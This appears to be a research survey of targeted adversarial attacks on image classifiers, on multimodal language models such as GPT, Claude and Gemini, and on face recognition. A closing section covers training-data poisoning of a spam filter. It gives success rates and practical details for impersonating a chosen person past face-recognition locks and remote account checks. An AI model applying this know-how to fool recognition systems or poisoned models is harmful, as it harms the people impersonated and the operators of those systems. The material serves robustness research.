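A target label is easier to reach when it is similar to the source label. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel, by any amount, in small photographs with ten possible labels, and tried to move each picture to each of the nine wrong labels. The classifier often labeled altered pictures of cats "dog" but hardly ever "automobile".

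A tight limit on how much an attacker can change a picture hinders targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. When Su and colleagues changed a single pixel, they could move 69% of pictures on one network to at least one wrong label, but only 20% of their attempts at a particular label succeeded. With three pixels, the figures rose to 87% and 41%.

Going from one label to another was usually about as easy as going back, but attacks often turned ships into airplanes and seldom did the reverse. Su and colleagues suggest that this depends on the shape of the boundary and on how close to it the pictures of each class lie. Distance has this effect in the three-label application system. The good application at (2, 1) is 2.24 from the nearest point where "refuse" ties for the highest score, while a bad application at (−1, 1), which the system refuses, is only 1.41 from the nearest tie for "approve".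 Getting the bad application approved therefore takes a smaller change than getting the good one refused, even though the same boundaries separate the labels. In the one-pixel tests, the lopsided pairs differed from network to network, so an attacker could not count on finding the same ones in another system.

In the theorem, the size of the target region matters only slightly. Reducing its share of the cube from a tenth to a millionth raises the margin ε0 from 0.86 to 2.10. The neighbouring regions may matter more, as results in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) suggest. The attack uses a public model that matches pictures with text to make one pattern per target label, and adds that pattern to every picture. On ImageNet it produced the label "hen" 70% of the time and "labrador retriever" only 23% of the time, though "labrador retriever" was among the network's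 five highest-scoring labels in 63% of cases. ImageNet has many labels for dog breeds, so the pattern probably made pictures look like dogs, and another breed often scored higher. Similarly, in the application system, an attack aimed at "refuse" can produce "review" instead.

Networks also use different image features to recognize different labels. Xu and colleagues tried five target labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. The table shows how often two families of networks, ResNets and vision transformers, gave the chosen label, averaged over several networks in each family. ResNets start with small patches of an image and gradually combine them, while vision transformers can relate distant parts of the image from the first layer.

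| Target label | ResNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| tiger | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| motorcycle | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| cup | 65.3% | 97.9% |
| road | 14.6% | 93.1% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the low figures to networks recognising some labels by colours or by coarse, smooth features, which an attack can't easily imitate. "Road" fits this explanation, since a road is mostly a broad, plain surface and the attack could change each pixel by no more than about an eighth of its range. A bicycle's spokes and thin tubes are easier to suggest with small changes. But "road" was easy to reach on vision transformers, so the difficulty also depends on the network. The public model on which Xu and colleagues made their patterns is itself a vision transformer, which may have helped the attack on networks of the same family.

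### Choosing which label to try

Most researchers testing a classifier's robustness pick a target label at random, or take the label the network ranks most or least likely for the picture. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, object that this ranking depends on incidental details such as the background, and that it differs between networks, which makes results hard to compare. They propose choosing labels by meaning instead. A language model turns each label's name into a list of numbers, and the tester picks the labels whose numbers are most and least similar to those of the correct label. The tester needs to do this only once, before attacking any pictures.

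The experiments used three ImageNet networks and five kinds of attack. The choice of target label made a large difference to weak attacks. On one network, the single-step fast gradient method reached the most similar label in 27% of cases and the least similar in 1%. The network gave some wrong label in 88% of cases with either target, so most attacks that missed the target still caused an error. With PGD, at least 99% of attacks reached the target, whether it was similar or not.

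Carlini and Wagner's results on ImageNet had shown the same pattern. The single-step method always found some wrong label, but it reached a random target only 2% of the time and never reached the least likely label. An iterative version reached them 99% and 98% of the time. A low success rate for a particular label may therefore reflect a poor attack rather than a label that is hard to reach. For example, Filus and Cruz-Duarte found that the Carlini–Wagner attack reached the most similar label in at most 47% of cases, whereas Carlini and Wagner reported reaching every target they tried. Filus and Cruz-Duarte presumably used less generous settings or limits.

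The source of the similarity scores mattered less than the choice between near and distant labels. Filus and Cruz-Duarte compared three trained models with WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges words in a tree. WordNet and CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, were best at finding easy targets. Attacks reached those targets about 55% of the time on average, against 46% to 48% for the targets picked by the two text-only models. WordNet was worst at finding hard targets. Its tree gives many distant words the same score, so the scores don't show which is the most distant. Attacks reached its least similar labels 44% of the time, compared with 39% for CLIP's.

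An attacker who will accept any wrong label has a different problem, which is to find the nearest one without trying them all. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences, tries the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a high score doesn't mean that a label is near. What counts is how far it trails the current label and how quickly a change to the input closes the gap. For a classifier that uses weighted sums, the distance to a tie between the current label y and another label i is

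( s(x, y) − s(x, i) ) / ‖w_y − w_i‖

where w_y and w_i are the two labels' weights. Suppose one label trails by 1 point and each unit of change closes the gap by 0.5. It is 2 units away. Another label trails by 3 points, but each unit of change closes the gap by 6, so it is only half a unit away. An attacker who went by scores alone would try the wrong one first.

A deep network doesn't use fixed weights, so Melamed and colleagues use the gradients at the original picture instead. They calculate this distance for the 100 highest-scoring labels and attack the nine nearest. In two of their examples, AutoAttack had failed, but their attack succeeded by targeting the labels ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

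Such cases are rare, at least on networks trained to resist attacks. On nine such networks, the new ordering lowered the share of pictures still classified correctly by at most 0.07 percentage points, or 7 pictures in 10,000. Its main benefit was speed. AutoAttack runs several other attacks to catch what its targeted attack misses, and the new ordering made these unnecessary, which cut testing time to between a third and a fifth of what it had been.

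This method helps an attacker only if more than one label will do, as when a saboteur would accept "review" in place of "refuse".

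## Does the attack work without access to the model?

Targeted attacks often work on image classifiers whose internals the attacker can't see, but they are much less reliable than attacks with full access, and some defences stop nearly all of them. Attackers without access have two methods. In a query attack, they send inputs to the system and learn from the scores or labels it returns. In a transfer attack, they make the altered input using a surrogate model and send only the finished result to the target.

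### Learning from the system's answers

If the system returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores. In the three-label application system, "approve" leads "refuse" by 6 points at (2, 1) and by 6.3 points at (2.1, 1). The lead grows by 3 points per unit of x1, so a saboteur who wants "refuse" would lower x1. Testing each number separately in a colour picture 224 pixels on a side would take more than 150,000 queries per step. Practical attacks therefore change many pixels at once in random directions and combine the results.

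Even when a system returns only a label, as many do, an attacker can start from an input that already gets the target label, such as a file the system has refused, and gradually make it more like the file they want misclassified, undoing any step that loses the label. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack among the methods that need only labels.

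A label gives much less information than a set of scores, so these searches take many queries. According to Xu and colleagues, reaching a chosen label usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries, more than many services allow. They also found that a transfer attack can shorten the search by providing a better starting point. They attacked a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255 (a limit of 16/255). Starting from a pattern made on a surrogate cut the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350.

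### Why a chosen label transfers badly

Models trained for similar tasks learn similar features, so when one misclassifies an altered input, another often does too. But the wrong labels closest to that input may differ between the models, so the second may not assign the label the attacker chose.

Suppose the saboteur uses the three-label system as a surrogate, and the lender's real system differs only in adding half a point to every "review" score. Both approve the application at (2, 1). The saboteur moves it to (−0.1, −0.1), where the surrogate scores "refuse" at 0 and the other two labels at −0.3. The real system scores "review" highest, at 0.2, and sends the file to an officer, so the attack still causes an error but not the refusal the saboteur wanted. Both systems would refuse the application at (−0.5, −0.5), but the saboteur would have to move it a distance of 2.92 instead of 2.37.

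Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures to fool four convolutional networks at once, changing each pixel by at most 16/255 of its range. They then tested the pictures on two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. A plain attack aiming for any wrong label succeeded on 32% of the pictures against ViT and 65% against Swin. When the same kind of attack aimed for a chosen label, it succeeded on only 0.0% and 0.9%, even with 300 steps instead of 10.

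### What improves targeted transfer

Improvements mostly work by stopping the search from exploiting the quirks of one surrogate. Using several surrogates helps, but averaging them may not be enough, given the 0.9% result. MBA, an attack that samples many slightly different versions of a surrogate, reached the chosen label on 15% of pictures for ViT and 52% for Swin in the same benchmark. Nie and colleagues' attack instead raises the average similarity to the target and penalises differences between surrogates, so that success on one cannot make up for failure on another.

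The attacker can also randomly resize, rotate, crop or partly cover the picture before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation has to work on all these versions. The Everywhere attack divides the picture into small regions and perturbs each one toward the target class, which spreads that class's features across the whole picture. Those features are then more likely to appear in whichever part a network relies on most.

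Attackers can also ignore the surrogate's labels and match its internal features, the intermediate measurements from which a network computes its scores. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, choose a picture of the target and solve

minimise Σ D( f_m(x + δ), f_m(x_target) ) such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

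Here f_m(x) is the set of features that surrogate m computes from picture x, D measures the distance between two sets of features, and the sum runs over all the surrogates. Jia and colleagues compare both a summary of the whole picture and clusters of small patches. Where a patch has no good counterpart in the target picture, the attack loosens the requirement to match it, because a forced match could depend on a similarity that appears in only one surrogate's features.

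All these attacks run a new search for every picture. A generator is a network that learns to produce the perturbation directly, and one generator can serve many target labels. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), argue that success depends on how complete the target's features are and how much of the picture they fill. When they covered the buttons in a photograph of a trench coat, a network's label changed to "lab coat" with 80% confidence. Adding patches of sea lion to the photograph instead changed the label to "sea lion" with 87% confidence, which rose to 99% with more patches.

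Their generator therefore starts from a picture-like representation of the target, which an image-generating model produces from the label's name. During training they blank out random blocks of the perturbation, so that the remaining parts have to carry the target's features alone. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the generator made DenseNet-121, a similar convolutional network, assign the chosen label to 88% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The rate for a vision transformer was 40%.

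### One public model as the surrogate

In most of these tests, the attacker has a surrogate trained on the same pictures as the attacked model. Outsiders rarely have such a surrogate, so Xu and colleagues replace it with the public model CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers. A picture and a fitting caption get similar lists, so CLIP can imitate a classifier with any set of labels if the attacker knows their names.

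The attacker also needs a public set of captioned or labelled pictures, which need not show the same kinds of things as the real system's data. The search adds a candidate pattern to a public picture, randomly transforms the result, and measures the direction in which CLIP's numbers for the picture moved. It compares this direction with the one from the correct label's text to the target's, and with the directions to all the other labels. It then adjusts the pattern to bring this direction closer to the target's and further from the rest. After 5,000 steps, the attacker has one pattern they can add to any picture.

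Comparing directions largely cancels out peculiarities of the public pictures. If they all have a blue tint, for instance, the tint is present both before and after the change, so most of it drops out of the difference. The competing labels and random transformations matter more. On ImageNet, with a limit of 32/255, the full attack reached the target label 78% of the time on ResNets. The success rate fell to 67% without directions, 20% without the competing labels and 2% without the random transformations. CLIP alone doesn't account for the attack's success either, since the best earlier attack that Xu and colleagues tried with CLIP averaged 28% across seven families of networks, against 70% for theirs.

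The limit of 32/255 is generous. On CIFAR-10, halving it reduced the success rate from 96% to 71%.

### Models with no labels in common

CLIP can represent almost any label, but an ordinary surrogate may lack the one the attacker wants. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a related label could be used instead. They made 30 broad classes from ImageNet and split them into two sets of 15. They trained two surrogates on one set and the six networks they would attack on the other.

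The attacker first shows the attacked network ordinary pictures from the surrogates' classes and records the labels it assigns. If it often labels lizards "snake", the attacker can use "lizard" as a stand-in for "snake" and alter other pictures so that their internal features in the surrogates resemble a lizard's. With a limit of 16/255, this produced the label "snake" 57% of the time on average. Using "small vehicle" to reach "large vehicle" worked 65% of the time, but only 6% of the time when the attack used the surrogates' output labels instead of their internal features.

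A close match between the added features and the target label did not guarantee success. The networks often mistook boats for large vehicles, but adding boat features to pictures produced the label "large vehicle" only 2% of the time, even though 60% of the altered pictures were mislabeled. Success also depended on the starting picture. The attack got pictures of monkeys labeled "snake" 84% of the time, but pictures of clothing only 32% of the time.

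A modest number of queries can make up for a poor surrogate. Using "monkey" to reach "mustelids", the weasel family, worked 24% of the time with transfer alone. Starting from the transferred attack and making 1,000 queries raised the rate to 81%, compared with 30% for queries alone.

### Success rates in the 2026 benchmark

Researchers usually choose their own surrogates and settings, so Wang and colleagues reran the main attacks under the same conditions. The table shows how often five of these attacks got the chosen label with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the same 1,000 pictures and a limit of 16/255. The last two columns show defended models, one with adversarial training and one with DiffPure, which adds noise to each picture and then removes it with an image-generating model.

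| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 6.2% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

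Success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of transfer. SU always worked on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but almost never on ViT. Wang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that attacks designed for a chosen label generally do better than adapted untargeted ones. L2T, which learns which transformations to apply to the picture, was designed for untargeted attacks but beat every method designed for targeted ones.

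L2T still succeeded 87% of the time against one defence, a network that cleans pictures with a learned denoiser. Another attack, OPS, appears to have reached the target label 36% to 49% of the time on four defended models where no other attack of its type exceeded 3%. But those rates look more like the rates for causing any wrong label, so successes may have been counted differently.

Adversarial training also protects better against some attacks than others. With an ordinary Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Liu and colleagues' generator reached the target 40% of the time on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, while Everywhere reached it 0.7% of the time. They also point out that a low rate doesn't mean the model recovered the correct label. Cleaning a picture can destroy enough detail to cause a different error.

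### Models that answer in words

Commercial image-and-text models describe a picture in free text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. The attacker therefore wants a description that fits the target, and researchers have to decide which descriptions fit. Xu and colleagues added their "hen" pattern to 100 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 16/255, and asked three models to classify the resulting images.

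| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The target and the real subject | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the target described as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the real subject | 16% | 20% | 18% |

They counted the first two rows as successes, which gives rates of 80%, 64% and 54%. If success required the model to name only the target, GPT-4o's rate would be 16%.

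In later attacks, the target is usually a whole picture, and the model is asked to describe the altered one. Nie and colleagues used three CLIP models as surrogates and sent no queries while making the pictures. They report an average success rate of 77% on ten commercial models, including 77% on GPT-5.4, 82% on Claude 4.6 and 81% on Gemini 3.1. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them and sometimes made the attack more effective. Jia and colleagues also report outperforming earlier attacks on both open-source and commercial models. A newer version is not necessarily safer, since the attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 69% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7.

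These rates depend heavily on how closely the description must match the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports that, at a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, its own attack succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time on models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini families, with average similarities between 0.41 and 0.61. M-Attack, an earlier method, scored 0.3% on GPT-5.4 at this threshold, whereas Nie and colleagues report 29% for it on the same model. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but the high rates probably include many descriptions that only partly match the target.

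### When the target is really in the picture

Attacks that transfer well to other models tend to add recognisable parts of the target to the image. If they add enough, the target label is no longer plainly wrong. GPT-4o, for example, described a hen as an unnatural layer over the picture, which is a fair description of what the attacker had done.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, explain why this is hard to avoid. An attack needs a picture that looks like the original but gets the target label. Robust classifiers tie each label closely to the appearance of the thing it names, so few pictures near a given photograph of a dog meet both conditions. Zhang and colleagues therefore generate new pictures of the same dog in other poses and places. This helps an attacker who can submit any picture, but not one who has to alter a particular file.

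Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, added a second object to the background of the picture. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 600 pairs of subjects and ImageNet target labels, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. Without the extra object, the target was among other networks' top five labels 2% of the time on average. When the extra object was the target itself, the rate was between 34% and 55%, depending on how they made the picture. With a different object that looked somewhat like the target, the rate was 3% to 7%, and giving that object some of the target's features raised it to 15% at most.

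People still chose the original subject as the main one in 5,398 of 5,400 pictures, but their answers don't show whether the target was also present. If a photograph of a dog has a zebra in the background, "zebra" is an incomplete label rather than a false one. These results are therefore weak evidence that an attack can force a classifier into a clear error.

The objection is weaker when the perturbation is small. Xu and colleagues showed altered pictures to ten volunteers, who rated nearly all of those with a perturbation limit of 16/255 as normal and could still name the real subject. In a loan file, the equivalent of drawing the target would be entering a low income or large debts, and a system that refused the file would be judging that false information correctly.

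### What an outside attacker needs

The attacker must be able to deliver the altered input intact. Wang and colleagues note that several studies tested perturbations finer than an ordinary image file can store, so some published success rates may not hold once the image is saved.

The attacker also needs to know what the labels mean, though not their exact wording. When Xu and colleagues reworded the labels the attacker saw, the attack's success rate fell by at most about five percentage points. For terms that CLIP did not recognize, four example pictures per class were enough for success rates above 90%.

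Finding a surrogate is easy for everyday objects, because public models already recognise them. It is probably harder for a lender's or employer's private records, and the transfer tests described here all used pictures. For the attack to work, the surrogate must also use the same features as the real system to recognise the target, and the real system must lack a defence that removes or resists the perturbation.

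Most attackers need more than one attempt. Even the best attack in the benchmark failed to produce the chosen label on ViT more than half the time. Someone who uploads their own picture can try several versions, or use a few hundred queries to improve one, but a saboteur who gets a single chance to alter another person's file can't do either.

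## Can one person be made to pass as another to face recognition?

In face recognition the labels are people, so a targeted attack makes the system mistake one person for another. Researchers have done this with printed glasses, stickers and 3D-printed parts of a face, including on commercial devices that check for a live face. The attacks worked in every photograph for some pairs of people and hardly ever for others.

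### How a system compares faces

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Mask*, describe the usual steps in face recognition. The system finds the largest face in a photograph, crops and centres it using the positions of the eyes and lips, and passes the resulting picture x to a neural network f. The network turns x into a vector f(x), a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Training places photographs of the same person close together and those of different people far apart.

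The system can then measure how alike two faces are by the angle between their vectors. The cosine of that angle, written sim, is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Verification checks a claimed identity, as when a phone decides whether to unlock. If v is the vector stored for the owner and τ is the threshold, the system accepts the face when

sim(f(x), v) ≥ τ

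In identification, the person doesn't claim a name, so the system compares the face with every enrolled person's stored vector. It returns the person whose vector is closest, as an ordinary classifier returns the label with the highest score. If the similarity of the closest vector is below the threshold τ, the system reports no match. A higher τ keeps out more strangers but also rejects more genuine users, so operators choose a compromise.

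### Impersonation and dodging

*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines the two goals for verification using distances, but equivalent conditions can be written using similarity. Let x be an ordinary photograph of the attacker, x' the altered photograph, a the attacker's stored vector and v the victim's.

Impersonation: sim(f(x), v) < τ, but sim(f(x'), v) ≥ τ

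Dodging: sim(f(x), a) ≥ τ, but sim(f(x'), a) < τ

In identification, an impersonator must also score higher for the victim than for everyone else on the list, including the attacker if enrolled.

An ordinary classifier gives each input one label, so an input that gets the target label loses its own. In face verification, one picture can match two people, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. Suppose the attacker's and victim's vectors are at right angles and the match threshold τ is 0.3. Turning the attacker's vector 17.5 degrees towards the victim's is enough for a match, and the turned vector still has a similarity of 0.95 to the original. When the researchers attacked models whose workings they did not know, most of the successful impersonations still matched the attacker too. A thief could therefore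 get through a door as someone else and still be identified in a later search of the footage.

In this example dodging needs a much larger turn, about 72.5 degrees. It is still usually easier, because almost any disturbance turns the vector away from the attacker's own, while very few turn it towards a particular stranger's. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) tested both attacks with stickers on ten people's foreheads. Dodging stickers cut the wearers' similarity to their own photographs from 0.92 to 0.31 on average, which widens the angle by about 49 degrees. Impersonation stickers raised the similarity to a chosen victim from 0.09 to 0.30, which narrows the angle by only about 12 degrees.

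Whether a similarity of 0.30 counts as a success depends on the threshold, τ. If τ were 0.3, five of the ten impersonation stickers would pass on average similarity, and five of the ten dodging stickers would hide their wearers. If τ were 0.4, two impersonation stickers would pass and nine dodging stickers would hide their wearers. So impersonation is not clearly harder than dodging at a low threshold, but a system that guards a door or an account has good reason to set a high threshold.

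### Glasses, hats and infrared lights

In 2016, three researchers wore eyeglass frames with a printed pattern to try to fool two face recognition networks whose workings they knew completely. One network recognised ten people and the other 143. Each wearer tried to pass as one randomly chosen person on each network. Two of the six attempts worked in every photograph, two in 88% and two in about 16%. When a minimum confidence score was required for a match, the first two still worked every time, the middle two fell to 75% and 48%, and the last two never worked. All three wearers avoided being recognised as themselves by both networks in at least 80% of photographs, though one needed larger frames. The conditions favoured the attackers, who stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression.

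The same team attacked Face++, a commercial service, without access to its model. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. But the team altered the photographs on a computer, and the service chose among only ten people.

A follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), trained a network to design eyeglass frames that look ordinary but mislead the face recognition system. It reports an average impersonation rate of about 70%, compared with 31% for earlier methods.

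Both projects attacked small classifiers. According to Zheng and colleagues, glasses of this kind fail against newer models such as ArcFace, which learn from tens of thousands of people and compare vectors instead of choosing from a fixed list. AdvHat, a sticker worn on a hat, was designed in 2020 to fool these newer models. Its designers tested it on ten people to stop ArcFace from recognising them. When Zheng and colleagues used the same method for impersonation, with full knowledge of ArcFace, it raised the average similarity only to 0.24. Hat stickers also transfer badly to other models, perhaps because a hat covers little of the face. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, stickers made for one known model, CosFace, fooled it 63% to 90% of the time when a single condition such as lighting varied, but fooled ArcFace less than 5% of the time.

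Cameras register infrared light that people can't see. Zhou, Tang and colleagues fitted small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap to throw spots of light on the wearer's face, and attacked FaceNet, a Google model they had full knowledge of. Dodging worked every time, because with enough light the system could no longer locate the eyes and mouth and found no face. For impersonation, they reported a figure of "over 70%", which is the share of cases in a collection of photographs where a computer search found a pattern of spots that should work. It doesn't measure how often a person wearing the cap would have passed as someone else.

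Some face recognition systems use near-infrared cameras to work in the dark. In tests of six such models, people wearing patterned glasses dodged recognition in 98% of attempts and impersonated someone else in 78%. A defence cut the success rate for impersonation to 37% but left the rate for dodging at 97%.

### Pose, light and printing errors

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the wearer turns or the light changes. As in transfer attacks, designers deal with this by optimising over many versions of the picture at once:

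minimise over δ the average over c of [ 1 − sim( f(c(x, δ)), v ) ]

Here δ is the pattern, and c is one combination of conditions such as pose, lighting, expression and the way a printer distorts colours. Zheng and colleagues began with easy conditions and gradually added harder ones. They then used a camera moving along a rail to photograph their ten volunteers under three levels of light and with four expressions.

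Designing the sticker for changes in expression helped. When one wearer looked sad, their similarity to the victim was 0.18 without a sticker, 0.22 with a sticker designed only for a neutral face, and 0.31 with one designed for all four expressions.

Yang and colleagues did the opposite, focusing most on the conditions where the pattern worked worst, but this seldom added more than two percentage points. Modelling the head in three dimensions helped more. Five volunteers wore 3D-printed glasses in front of CosFace, a face recognition model, and each tried to pass as a person from a public photo collection. They succeeded 65% of the time when they tilted their heads up and down, 69% when they turned them from side to side and 72% when the lighting changed. With the best earlier method, the success rate was 42% to 58%.

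With a real camera, all these conditions vary at once. In the simulations, the attack's success rate against CosFace, which the attacker knew, fell from at least 87% when one condition varied to 72% when all of them did. Against ArcFace, which the attacker did not know, it fell from 40–54% to 31%.

### Commercial systems that check for a live face

Many commercial systems also try to tell a live face from a photograph or a mask. Some require the user to blink or turn, while others check the picture without requiring any action, sometimes also using depth or infrared cameras. A depth camera can detect that a printed pattern is flat, so *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) used 3D-printed pieces that cover the eyes and nose and follow the shape of a face.

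Volunteers tested 50 attacker-victim pairs without access to the commercial models. Face-matching services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent gave the pairs average scores between about 9 and 24 out of 100 without the printed pieces, and between 75 and 84 with them. Four commercial services for silent fake detection accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50 as live.

The more demanding test used two phones and two access-control systems, which had to match the face to the victim and accept it as live. One device let 23 of the 50 attackers through. It matched 33 of them to the victim, but its live-face check stopped ten of those. The other three devices let the attacker through in 6, 7 and 3 of the ten attacker-victim pairs tried on each. Ten pairs per device is too few to rank them.

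Part of the success came from making the printed piece resemble the victim. In tests on photographs, a search that started from the victim's face fooled one commercial service 85% of the time, compared with 45% when it started from random noise. The finished piece is therefore partly a mask, and a match is less purely an error than one caused by a few odd colours on a pair of glasses, though the effect on the victim is the same.

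These results are for devices that were on sale in 2023 or earlier, and manufacturers may have improved them since. The attack is also laborious, because it takes specialised printing and a precise fit, as Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues note in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026). They looked instead for patterns that anyone could paint on, but only for dodging. In trials with 20 people, the patterns worked less well than expected from simulations, and in the simulations they had mixed results against recent transformer models.

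### A reflected face

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, placed a sheet of glass between the camera and the attacker's face so that it reflected the victim's face from a tablet. The camera records a mixture:

captured image = (1 − R) · attacker + R · victim

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% here, so the victim's picture has to be much brighter than the attacker. The attack needs no knowledge of the model. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tried it on five open-source models with the faces of 100 people. They used two thresholds, at which 5% and 1% of comparisons between different people would wrongly match. The table shows the share of video frames that each model accepted as the victim, and as a third person who was neither attacker nor victim.

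| Model | Victim, at 5% | Third person, at 5% | Victim, at 1% | Third person, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

The attack's highest reported success rate was 33%, for ArcFace at the looser threshold. Most of those matches were to the third person, and at the stricter threshold ArcFace never accepted the victim. As a targeted attack, it therefore worked in at most 9% of frames. Some frames had weak reflections, so a bright reflection may work better. MagFace resisted the attack best but also rejected 15% of genuine users.

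The paper also reports that the reflections got past live-face checks. This is hard to credit, because the test used photographs of the attackers' faces on a laptop screen instead of living people. Such checks are meant to reject photographs, but three of them accepted 90% to 95% of these even without any reflection. With the reflection at full strength, they accepted between 80% and 95%.

### Are some people easier to impersonate?

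Some impersonations are easier than others, and resemblance explains only part of the difference. In 2016, a 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of photographs. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the least similar pair started with a similarity of −0.08 and reached only 0.21. Another pair rose from 0.03 to 0.41, while a third started higher, at 0.12, and also reached only 0.21.

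Success may depend on the victim as well as on the particular pairing of wearer and victim. Two wearers who tried to pass as the third person in the group reached 0.35 and 0.41, while two others who tried to pass as the fourth reached only 0.21 and 0.24. With the hat stickers, the values were lower, but the third person was again the easier target. This hints that some faces are easier to impersonate, but two attackers per victim are too few to confirm it.

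These experiments provide almost no evidence about differences between demographic groups. Most had between three and ten wearers, too few to compare groups. Fitzsimmons and Czajka chose their 100 people to vary in sex, age and race, but they report rates only for the whole set. Differences would be expected if a model places the faces of some group closer together than those of others. Two members of that group would start with a higher similarity, so an attacker would need a smaller change to reach the same threshold. Testing this would require many pairs of people within and between groups, all with the same threshold and kind of disguise.

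### Whose identity the attacker uses

An attacker could impersonate an employee wherever face recognition unlocks a door or a computer. The attacker needs a few minutes unobserved and a photograph of the employee, which can often be found on social media. If the attack succeeds, the system records the employee as having been there. Repeated attempts make success much more likely. At the stricter threshold, AdaFace accepted the reflected victim in only 5.5% of frames, but it accepted at least one frame in 22 of the 100 videos. A lock that allows unlimited attempts is therefore easier to fool than one would expect from the acceptance rate for a single image.

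An attacker who opens a client's account from home faces fewer obstacles. The check is usually one-to-one, against a stored photograph or an identity document, so the attacker doesn't have to look more like the client than like anyone else on a list. Nobody is watching, and the attacker can choose the light and hold still, which removes most of the difficulties that wearers had in the experiments. The attacker must still meet the match threshold and pass the live-face check, but the silent checks tested in 2023 stopped fewer than one in five attackers.

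Watchlists work by identification, and there the length of the list matters. If each comparison has a chance p of a false match and the list holds N people, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is roughly

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the chance of a false match with each listed person is one in a thousand, someone compared against a list of 1,000 people has a 63% chance of matching at least one of them, even without an attack. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only approximately true, but it shows why operators of long lists need very strict thresholds. As with other classifiers, a longer list doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular label. In the 2016 team's digital tests, impersonation always worked on the networks with 10 and 143 people, but only 92% of the time on the one with 2,622.

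An attacker can't easily use these disguises to get an innocent passer-by matched to a listed suspect, because the passer-by would have to wear one. A more practical attack is to commit an offence while disguised as somebody else, so that a search of the footage returns that person's name. Someone who only wants to avoid recognition may also be matched to another person unintentionally, as happened in a quarter of ArcFace's frames at the looser threshold. That person would have had no contact with the attacker or the camera.

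## How can altered training data turn a label against one person or firm?

An attacker who can't alter the victim's face or file can alter the examples the model learns from to move the boundary between two labels. The attacker needs a way to contribute training data, and the operator has to train the model on it. The attacker must also know enough about the victim's input to move the boundary past it.

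### A rival's bid in the spam folder

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a "focused attack" on SpamBayes, a filter that labels email as spam, legitimate or "unsure". In its example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer junk emails containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competitor's products and staff. These emails are correctly labeled as spam in the training data. When the filter next retrains, perhaps a week later, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam and filters out the competitor's bid.

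SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

P(w) = r_spam(w) / ( r_spam(w) + r_legit(w) )

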